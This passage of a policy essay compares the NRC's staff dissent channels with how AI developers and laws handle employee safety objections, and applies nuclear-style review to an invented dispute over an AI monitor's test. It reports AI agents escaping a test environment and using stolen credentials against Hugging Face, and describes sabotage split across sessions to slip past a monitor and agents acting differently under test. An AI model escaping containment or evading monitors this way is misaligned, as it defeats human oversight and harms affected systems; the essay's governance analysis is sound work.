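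Participants defended the DPO process. A former branch chief recalled that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it. Another participant said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO." But participants complained that a case could take years and draw people away from more important work. Some blamed managers who were not technical enough to settle a dispute with their own staff. Others pointed out that some employees don't expect to overturn a decision and only want the agency to record their view.

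Lutz and Cole recommend that managers first ask what the employee wants, narrow the issue, and offer ways to settle it without a full review. This is sensible for an employee who only wants a record. They also recommend that the employee confirm a written summary of a DPO, although the panel already had to seek the employee's agreement on one under the 2023 directive. Most importantly, they recommend that the NRC continue to scale its response to the safety significance of the issue. The agency did much of this the following March, when it introduced its screening tool and shorter time goals.

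DPOs take up little staff time in total. Staff filed about three a year between 2004 and 2014. Even if all three members of each panel had worked on nothing else for the full 75 business days they used to have, the panels would have occupied the equivalent of about three full-time staff in an agency of several thousand. Managers and other staff also spend time on each case, but DPOs seem unlikely to account for much of the NRC's delay.

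A slow DPO mostly hurts the person who filed it, but a slow non-concurrence can keep an applicant waiting for a license. In the past, applicants could wait about as long for a non-concurrence as for the committee's letter. The case for speed is therefore stronger for non-concurrences, but the NRC shortened the DPO process the most.

### Unfamiliar reactors and shorter deadlines

The opposing argument is that the NRC is reducing independent review just as it needs more of it. Many of the reactors now before the agency use sodium, helium or molten salt as a coolant. Bowen and colleagues compare the situation to the early years of licensing, when the staff met many safety problems for the first time. The NRC (2026) has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year, including the first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled design. The staff have less operating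 experience with such designs, so they are more likely to miss a safety problem, and a tighter deadline gives them less time to find it.

In October 2026 the NRC also finalized a rule that lets license applicants reuse data from the Energy and Defense Departments, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reusing good test data avoids waste, but if NRC staff do less of their own analysis, there is more reason for someone else to ask whether the earlier tests covered the right conditions.

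Bowen and colleagues add a political reason. President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without cause, and other commissioners have told Congress they worry about further firings. A public letter from outside experts makes it harder to approve a weak application under pressure, so the committee has value beyond the design changes it has obtained.

Even so, the committee need not review everything. Bowen and colleagues doubt that it would add much if a company built another AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the committee has already reviewed that design. It is hard to separate cases like this from those that only look routine, and to decide who should make that judgment.

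### Who chooses what the committee reviews

Congress has considered this question several times. In 1962, when Congress was about to end automatic reviews of license amendments, the safeguards committee's chairman, Frank Gifford, asked that the committee continue to see all the substantial ones. Even for comparatively small changes, he testified, "I don't think we are yet well enough able to judge the consequences." He feared that the AEC would approve significant changes without the committee's scrutiny, though he did not want to review every detail.

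Two later bills, neither of which Congress passed, would have ended automatic reviews of new reactors. The AEC's 1974 proposal would have let the commissioners choose which applications the committee reviewed. The NRC's proposal a year later would have given that choice to the committee, though the commissioners could still have asked for a review. The committee's members unanimously supported the NRC's version.

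The recent proposals mostly resemble the AEC's. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance recommended in 2023 that the committee review only novel and safety-significant issues, as directed by the NRC. Bowen and colleagues prefer the 1975 version, even though two of the three have worked with the Alliance. They point out that the commissioners have less technical breadth than the committee and would probably take advice from the staff, who might not want their analysis reviewed. The November 2026 rule instead gives the commissioners more control over the committee's work that the Atomic Energy Act does not require.

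The reactor safeguards committee's record on license renewals suggests that a committee can choose its own work without keeping too much of it. After reviewing eight applications, the members dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee's discussion, which cut the time applicants and staff spent with them by two-thirds. They could do this with some confidence because they had already looked closely at several similar cases, which would not be true for a first-of-its-kind reactor.

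### Ranking an objection before reviewing it

Lutz and Cole suggest borrowing from an NRC inspection process to handle staff objections. When an inspector is unsure whether the plant's license covers some feature, and the question is clearly of very low safety significance, the inspector can stop pursuing it, write down why, and return to it if new information appears.

This works when the issue matters little whichever side is right. The three project managers who wanted extra paragraphs in the gas-cooled reactor assessment raised such an issue. Even if they were completely right, no reactor would have become less safe while the NRC considered their objection.

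Joram Hopenfeld's objection about cracked steam generator tubes was different, because the staff's estimate of the risk was about 140 times lower than his. As one former commissioner told the workshop, "Risk is in the eye of the beholder." Ranking his objection by the staff's estimate would have put it near the bottom, and would have assumed the staff were right about the risk he was questioning. Since the ACRS rejected his main conclusion, a low ranking might have looked correct, but a quick dismissal would have left the gaps in the staff's analysis in place.

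A fairer way to rank objections is to assume that the employee is right and ask how much it would matter. The gas-cooled reactor paragraphs would still rank low, and Hopenfeld's case would rank high. But anyone can describe a catastrophe, so somebody has to check that the claim is at least plausible. That check is the beginning of a review, though it could be much shorter than a full panel review. Someone outside the office whose decision is in dispute should do it.

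#### What a missed objection would look like

Suppose the engineer in the Kemmerer example files a DPO, and the NRC ranks it low because TerraPower plans to keep the sodium and the salt apart. A manager answers it in 11 business days. In 2030, after the company has built its heat exchangers and changing the design has become very expensive, its own research shows that a credible failure could bring dangerous amounts of sodium and salt into contact.

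For four years, this mistake would have looked just like a success, and the agency would have counted the case as meeting its time goal. The engineer might have left, and whoever found the problem in 2030 might never learn that someone had already raised it.

The opposite mistake is to give a full review to an objection that turns out to be trivial. This takes up some weeks of several people's time, and the mistake is obvious as soon as the panel reports. An agency that sees only this kind of error will tend to correct for it by screening objections more strictly each year.

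The NRC could look for objections it has wrongly ranked low by giving a random few of the low-ranked ones a full review. This would be slow because so few objections are filed. If the agency checked two a year and one in ten had the wrong ranking, it would take about five years on average to find the first mistake. But with so few filings, the NRC could also give a full review to every objection that isn't plainly minor.

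### Who is left to sit on a panel

That depends on having people to do the reviews. The NRC lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of the departures were voluntary retirements. The White House wants to cut a further 196 full-time positions in fiscal year 2027, or 7 percent of the workforce according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. That implies about 2,800 positions before the cut, so the agency has probably lost around a sixth of its people in two years.

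In 2024, Congress gave the NRC powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganization and a workforce planning tool, which they had delayed several times.

Retirements are a particular problem for DPO panels, which need people who know the subject but did not work on the disputed decision. In a small specialty, one or two departures could leave nobody suitable. The NRC already had trouble finding a panel in 2000, when it gave Hopenfeld's case to the ACRS instead. The ACRS could take such cases again, but it has now been ordered to shrink too.

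Both sides can use these figures. With fewer specialists, each week one of them spends on a panel is a larger loss to licensing, particularly since panel members now work on the objection full-time. But an overstretched staff will also make more mistakes, and newer employees may not know why the agency adopted a rule. One workshop participant said, "The exodus of quality talent scares the hell out of me." The staff losses seem a good reason to drop reviews of repeated designs and routine renewals, which would free experts for harder cases, but not to give a difficult objection less attention.

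The White House budget would also cut the Inspector General's funding by 24 percent. If that office then runs fewer staff surveys or investigates fewer complaints of reprisal, the NRC will find it harder to tell why so few people object.

### The request from Congress

The letter that Senator Murray and Representative Kaptur sent to Nieh in September 2026 could produce some of the missing evidence. Besides requesting the dissent files and ACRS letters, they asked which reviews and inspections the NRC had deferred or narrowed to make room for the rule changes. They also asked how the agency would detect unintended harm, and what results would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. In the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, they expressed particular concern about a proposal to drop the rule that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

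If Congress had management's response to each objection, it could see whether the NRC had answered the technical argument or had only judged it unimportant. Some of the files would probably also show how the new screening worked in disputes about the agency's own reforms, in which its leaders have a stake.

The 15-day deadline passed on October 3, and there appears to be no public reply as of early December. Murray and Kaptur are the senior minority members of the subcommittees that handle the NRC's budget, so they can press the agency but cannot compel an answer on their own. Nieh took about three weeks to answer an earlier request from Murray, for more time for the public to comment on the radiation proposal. Nieh (2026) refused, writing that 45 days was enough.

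## How AI companies and governments now handle staff objections

In the United States, an AI company needs no license to release a new model, so it decides for itself whether the model is safe enough, and its executives approve the safety assessment. Several large developers have published rules on how they do this and how their staff can raise concerns.

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies thinks its tests measured the wrong thing and so badly underestimate how much a new model could help someone break into computer systems. Nobody broke a rule or hid anything. The company ran every test that its policy requires, and the executives read the results before they approved the release.

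At the NRC, an employee in this position could file a non-concurrence or a DPO and would normally get a written answer to the technical argument. AI companies and legislators have mostly prepared instead for cases where someone breaks the law or company policy. If a company is accused of skipping a required test, an investigator needs records and witnesses, and the employee who reported it mainly needs protection. Judging whether the tests were any good requires specialists who understand them and did not design them. The researcher who objects needs protection too, since people who expect to lose their jobs tend to keep quiet, but protection alone does not establish whether the tests were wrong.

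### Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the capabilities and safeguards of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's specialists draft the assessment. The company then asks for comments from staff, especially on weak methods and missing evidence, and usually from trusted outsiders as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing or developing models. They then send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that can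 appoint directors.

The researcher's criticism could therefore reach the directors, much as a non-concurrence form goes to the NRC's commissioners with the document it disputes. But the policy does not require anyone to reply to comments, and the directors normally see them only after the executives have decided. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

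The reports also come out on a calendar schedule rather than with each model release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but the policy does not describe the same round of internal comments on that analysis. A researcher who objects to a particular release might have no draft to comment on.

Anthropic has a more formal process for suspected breaches of the policy. Staff can report a breach anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work for that officer. Staff must be able to take complaints about the officer to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. An update published in March (Anthropic, 2026) also lets employees ask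 informally about a possible violation.

The researcher has no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Using that forum or commenting on the next Risk Report would probably be the best option.

Anthropic said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). By March 2026, Anthropic had published the part about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, still wanted to know how this part fitted with Anthropic's rules on other wrongdoing and how far it covered research partners and contractors.

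#### Outside reviewers

Anthropic has also let outsiders publish their criticism. For a pilot risk report in 2025, it got written reviews from an internal team that stress-tests its safety work and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both groups accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published one review of the version it first received and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see which criticisms the changes would address. At the NRC, by contrast, if a reviewer wins a change and then signs off, the official copy does not record the objection.

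Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

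The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the executives will normally have made their decision by the time they comment. The policy says Anthropic will try to move the review earlier. The ACRS has an advantage because it writes its letter before the NRC decides on the license.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review of the report's misalignment assessment (the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend) by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude might catch mistakes that people miss, but it can't replace an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and the assessment is partly about how far people can trust models like it.

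### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, makes the first recommendation. It can recommend approval or ask for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

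OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds a written justification. It covers why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, an employee who can see the document could point out that the company has already conceded that its reasoning may need review. The framework allows OpenAI to consult outside experts but does not require it to.

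These arrangements may not last. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework because an upcoming model, Astra, had come close to the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. That month OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

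#### Two kinds of concern

OpenAI published an expanded policy on staff concerns in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. In the policy, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", which include any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

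The company investigates misconduct formally. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally gives the employee an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may check about a month later whether the employee has suffered for speaking up.

OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. An employee who wants a concern to get more attention can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use an anonymous line through which the team can ask follow-up questions. Compliance then consults specialists and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it. The policy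 does not treat this review as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. Compliance tells an anonymous employee when the review has finished, but the policy describes no appeal and no written answer to the technical argument.

This process could easily leave our researcher's objection unresolved. The executives had the test results, so Compliance could reasonably find that the right people had decided with enough information. That would not settle whether the tests measured the right thing, which is the only point in dispute. Compliance could instead send the concern to the Safety Advisory Group, but that group advised on the release. The NRC's DPO process has a similar weakness, since the head of the responsible office makes the decision, but only after a panel from outside the review has reported.

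The distinction between misconduct and a safety concern is also hard to apply. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether this was intentional, yet intent could determine whether anyone investigates.

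### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's published rules come closest to the NRC's in requiring a safety case. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

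The February framework does not explain how someone who helped write the safety case could object to it, or whether the governance body would see the objection. It also gives staff no way to appeal. Google DeepMind publishes safety information about its models, but it does not have to disclose in a published assessment that any contributors disagreed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

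On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI allegedly fired them for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. They denied mishandling information and wrote that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

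ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute. Korbak said the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

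OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. It is also unclear whether any of the three had filed a concern under the January policy, so the case is weak evidence of how well that process works.

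OpenAI's policy does not say how much employees may tell an outside reviewer the company has invited in, such as METR, a private nonprofit. The policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct and protects reports to government authorities. Employees who want to be candid with an invited reviewer will now have to guess what they are allowed to say.

The researchers' fear about their colleagues could be justified even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because firings can have a chilling effect without being reprisals. A staff survey would be better evidence of whether that happened at OpenAI than the letter, because the three people who wrote it had already left and had a dispute with the company.

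### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, if those employees report a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It also protects them when they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. To count as a catastrophe under the act, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

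Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such matters internally, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. The law therefore sets a timetable for concerns serious enough to qualify, while OpenAI's own policy does not.

The researcher might qualify, since a model that is good at hacking could conceivably cause damage on that scale. But a serious doubt about a test is hard to present as reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger, and NRC staff face a similar difficulty under federal whistleblower law. Even an employee who qualifies has no right to an independent technical review, only to protection and news of the investigation.

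SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so employees can report breaches of some company promises as violations of the law. Companies choose which promises to put in that framework. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirement and uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers its legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that breaches its better-known policy therefore does not automatically violate California law.

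In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. According to OpenAI's policy, the protection can also cover former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. People can report inside the company or to a national or EU authority. The European AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

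The directive protects someone who goes to the press only in limited cases, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time, when the public is in imminent danger, or when reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A researcher who thinks a lawful test was poorly designed would usually have no breach to report.

The United States has no comparable federal law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have passed. It would protect employees who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could take a retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide in time, to a federal court. The bill would help people at companies outside California,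 though it too addresses retaliation rather than technical disputes.

### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

In a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, AI companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. How much an audit helps a researcher who raises an objection depends on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already plans to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, but under its policy this review will not cover "substantive outcomes". An auditor with that brief would report no problem if the company had run every required test. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more useful to the researcher because METR assesses the argument itself. The new safety teams could also help by giving more people the job of checking a release, but their members will still work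 for the company whose decisions they question.

### The company procedures beside the NRC's

Anthropic and OpenAI do better than the NRC on anonymity because both accept anonymous reports, whereas the NRC requires someone to know who filed a DPO. OpenAI also opens its process to everyone who works for it, including contractors, on almost any safety subject. The NRC's main advantages are a written technical answer, a numerical time goal and, for DPOs, an outside panel and an appeal.

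| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC DPO | Anthropic: comment on a Risk Report | Anthropic: report of a policy breach | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who worked on the draft | Any employee; contractors on matters connected with their work | Staff whom the company asks for comments | Any member of staff | Anyone who works for OpenAI |
| Written record | Form with the objection and management's response | Filing, panel report and decision memo | Comments go to the executives, the board and the trust; no reply required | The company documents the report and its findings | Compliance tracks the concern; no written technical answer required |
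| Independence of the reviewer | Senior executive above the signer | Panel normally from outside the review; the responsible office decides | The executives who approve the report | A choice of recipients, including a board member if the complaint is about the responsible officer | Compliance, with company specialists |
| Deadline | Goal of 11 to 15 business days | Goal of 11 to 21 business days | None stated | "Promptly" | None stated |
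| Appeal | None, but the employee can file a DPO later | Yes, for employees | None described | None described | None described |
| Publication | Management decides | Management decides | Not required | Optional notice if the company confirms a serious breach | None described |

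## Adapting the nuclear channels to reviews of AI safety cases

In a safety case for an AI model, the developer makes a claim about the model's safety, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the ability to hide its actions as well as the best humans can. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

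Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged the safety case's reasoning and evidence. Severe harm doesn't always require stealth. For example, in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not show top-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability in real use.

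Google DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers and could comment on their draft, but it did not have to answer them. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

### Who has proposed nuclear-style review for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four areas, only one of which is domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, that private companies develop it, and that it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

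The proposal closest to the NRC's dissent process comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The paper considers what should happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task). She recommends copying the DPO process, with a three-person panel from outside the objector's chain of command, a surrogate to protect the objector's identity, and an appeal. Members of the project's internal audit team could sit on the panel, and contractors could also file objections. She wants the process to resolve disagreements, because some agencies' dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear them.

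She would also create a board of technical experts with more power than the ACRS. The project's staff would present a safety case to the board at several points, including before training a model and before using it internally, and would need a supermajority vote to proceed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people.

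Hastings-Woodhouse is somewhat optimistic about the NRC's process, which guarantees neither anonymity nor consensus. The government project she describes would both build the AI and judge its safety, whereas the NRC's processes are only for the regulator's own staff, so an engineer at the reactor developer TerraPower cannot file a DPO. The people who could object to a private AI company's safety case usually work for that company, so they have more to lose by objecting than NRC staff do.

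Other proposals deal with standing expert review. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded standards body whose board would have an independent majority. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become a condition of deployment in the United States. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licensing regulator with a scientific advisory group.

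*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives a more detailed design. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. In Thomas's version for AI, each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee across companies and could take emerging risks straight to the body's board. A developer that disputed a finding could go through settlement talks and a formal ruling, then appeal to the board, the government supervisor and finally a court. Thomas does not provide a similar appeal for an employee who thinks the body has been too lenient with the employer.

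None of these plans shows how staff objections and review by a standing committee would be combined for a particular AI safety case. The following example applies the NRC's steps to a company. The example and its numbers are invented.

### A disputed test of a monitor

A company plans to release an AI agent that writes and runs software for customers. A second AI model, the monitor, reviews the agent's actions and alerts staff to anything suspicious. In the safety case, the company claims that the monitor would catch the agent if it tried to sabotage a customer's systems. As evidence, the company describes a test in which staff told the agent to attempt 400 acts of sabotage. The monitor flagged 388 of them, or 97 percent.

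A security engineer who has to sign the safety case finds two problems. First, the monitoring team had used 300 of the attacks to adjust the monitor. The monitor caught all 300, but only 88 of the other 100. Second, every attack took place within a single session, but customers will let the agent work for weeks and keep notes between sessions. The agent could add one harmless-looking piece of code on Monday and another on Thursday that together open a security hole.

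#### The objection before release

The engineer declines to sign and files a two-page objection that identifies the disputed claim, explains the two gaps and describes a test, using new attacks spread over several sessions, that would resolve the dispute. The engineer suggests releasing the agent without memory between sessions until the company has run that test.

The form goes to the vice president above the manager responsible for the release. The vice president accepts the engineer's correction and changes 97 percent to 88 percent in the safety case, but overrules the engineer's main objection and approves the release with the memory turned on, writing that the monitor is only one of several safeguards. The executives receive the objection and the reply with the safety case.

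The engineer then files a second objection, as an NRC employee could file a DPO. An objection after the decision may be more useful here than for a reactor, because the company runs the agent on its own servers and can turn off the agent's memory in an afternoon. TerraPower could not easily redesign a heat exchanger it had already built. But if the AI company had let people download the model, it could not take the copies back.

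#### The agreed issues

The first draft of the issue statement is "Does the monitor reliably detect sabotage?" A panel could answer yes because of the 88 percent and never consider attacks that last several days. The engineer and the panel instead agree on three questions, adapted from the way Barrett and colleagues weighed Google DeepMind's test results:

1. Are the 400 attacks a fair sample of the sabotage the agent might attempt?
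2. How well did the monitor do on attacks that the team had not used to adjust it?
3. Do the results support the company's claim when the agent works across many sessions?

They leave out whether the agent has any tendency toward sabotage, which the company addresses elsewhere in the safety case.

#### The panel's report

The chair comes from another division, the second member from the engineer's list of suggestions, and the third from an outside group that tests monitors. None of them worked on this monitor. They read the test records, interview both sides and have the company's testers write 60 new attacks that run over several sessions. The monitor catches 39 of them, or 65 percent.

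All three members agree that the original attacks were too narrow and that 88 percent is the right figure for new attacks within one session. Two conclude that the evidence does not support the company's claim for longer work. The third thinks the 65 percent figure is too pessimistic, because the testers knew how the monitor worked and a real agent might not. The panel reports both opinions.

#### The decision and the appeal

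The NRC normally lets the responsible office decide, but the company gives the decision to the head of a division that had no part in the release. The division head accepts the 65 percent figure but leaves the memory on, reasoning that an agent intent on sabotage would make many attempts. If each attempt has a 35 percent chance of going undetected, the chance that five in a row all go undetected is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

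The engineer appeals because this calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the monitor misses an attack because it cannot connect events in different sessions, it will probably miss the same kind of attack every time. The chance that all five go undetected could then be close to 35 percent. The NRC had to consider a similar question at Palo Verde, where the fault that wrecked one emergency generator might also have affected the other.

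An independent director on the company's board hears the appeal and agrees with the engineer. The company must turn off the agent's memory until the monitor reaches a required score on attacks that last several sessions. The director sets that score in writing before anyone runs the new test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

#### The committee's letter

Two months later, a standing committee of outside experts reviews the safety case for the company's next agent. It would have done so even if nobody had objected to the first. The members read the file on the monitor but do not rule on the dispute again. In a public letter, they recommend that the company report results on new attacks separately from results on attacks it used to adjust a monitor, and that it test across sessions whenever an agent has memory.

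One member adds a comment that an agent might behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a monitor that catches staged sabotage might miss real sabotage. The committee leaves the details of the attacks out of its letter because they could help someone evade the monitor. The company publishes a reply to the letter.

### Fitting the process between model releases

The NRC's old goal was to finish a DPO in 135 business days, or 27 weeks. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected the published account of the tests and risks of Claude Fable 5, a model it had released by then (Anthropic 2026). A 27-week review that began that day would end on about December 31. Anthropic has already released a successor, Fable 5.1.

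METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give a better idea of how quickly a review can be done. METR (2026) published its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, 29 days after the date of the version it had examined. The review of Anthropic's argument about automated research took longer. METR began it on March 6, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 13 business days, a draft after 27 and the final text after 36. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

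Under the following timetable, the engineer's dispute would go from the first objection through the appeal in 35 business days, or seven weeks, not counting any gap between the release and the second filing.

| Stage | NRC goal in 2023 (business days) | Shorter timetable | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection before release | Set by the document's due date | 5 | Managers can recheck old results but can't run a long new test |
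| Screening, settlement talks and choosing a panel | 30 | 3 | Little time to settle informally; potential panel members must already be on call |
| Panel review, including agreement on the issues | 75 | 13 | Time for only one round of new tests |
| Decision | 30 | 4 | Less consultation with other teams |
| Total for the second objection | 135 | 20 | |
| Appeal, including time to file | 92 | 10 | No new experiments |

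Thirteen days is very little time for the panel. Three people working full-time would put in 39 person-days. Barrett and colleagues had six people working about one day a week for three months, or about 78 person-days, although they examined a whole safety case and the panel would have only three questions.

A panel with so little time will find it easier to show that a claim lacks evidence than to show that it is false. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff in which the lowest risk they could choose was "less than 50 percent". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. A panel that met at the time of release would not have had that evidence.

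The company therefore needs to decide in advance what happens when a panel finds a claim unproven. If the release continues unchanged, an objection has no effect even when the panel agrees with it. Stopping the whole release would let anyone block a model by asking for evidence that would take a year to collect. A reasonable middle course is to hold back only the feature that depends on the claim, as the director did with the agent's memory.

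Two other changes would make the schedule easier to meet. If companies shared models with reviewers 30 days before release, as Hassabis suggests, the 20-day process could finish before customers got access. The company could also attach an objection to the disputed argument rather than to one version of the model. Then the engineer would not have to start again if the company reused the same monitor and test for its next agent.

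### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The NRC can refuse a license, which gives its staff's objections some force. Most places don't require a license to release an AI model, but the US government has stopped releases anyway. In June 2026, it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules, as Axios reported. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a policy group's plan for federal legislation, describes the government as holding back models on "unspecified criteria". An employee cannot show that a safety case fails to meet unpublished criteria.

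ARI also points out that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July 2026, would treat protection as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, the engineer could prove that the monitor misses a third of long attacks and still lose the dispute to a manager who expected large benefits from the agent.

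Technical standards are also underdeveloped. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) catalogs where AI risk management lacks consensus or departs from established methods. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, they had to define "severe harm" themselves because the company had not. A panel can work without agreed standards, but it should state which definition it used. Otherwise, the two sides may argue over test results when they really disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

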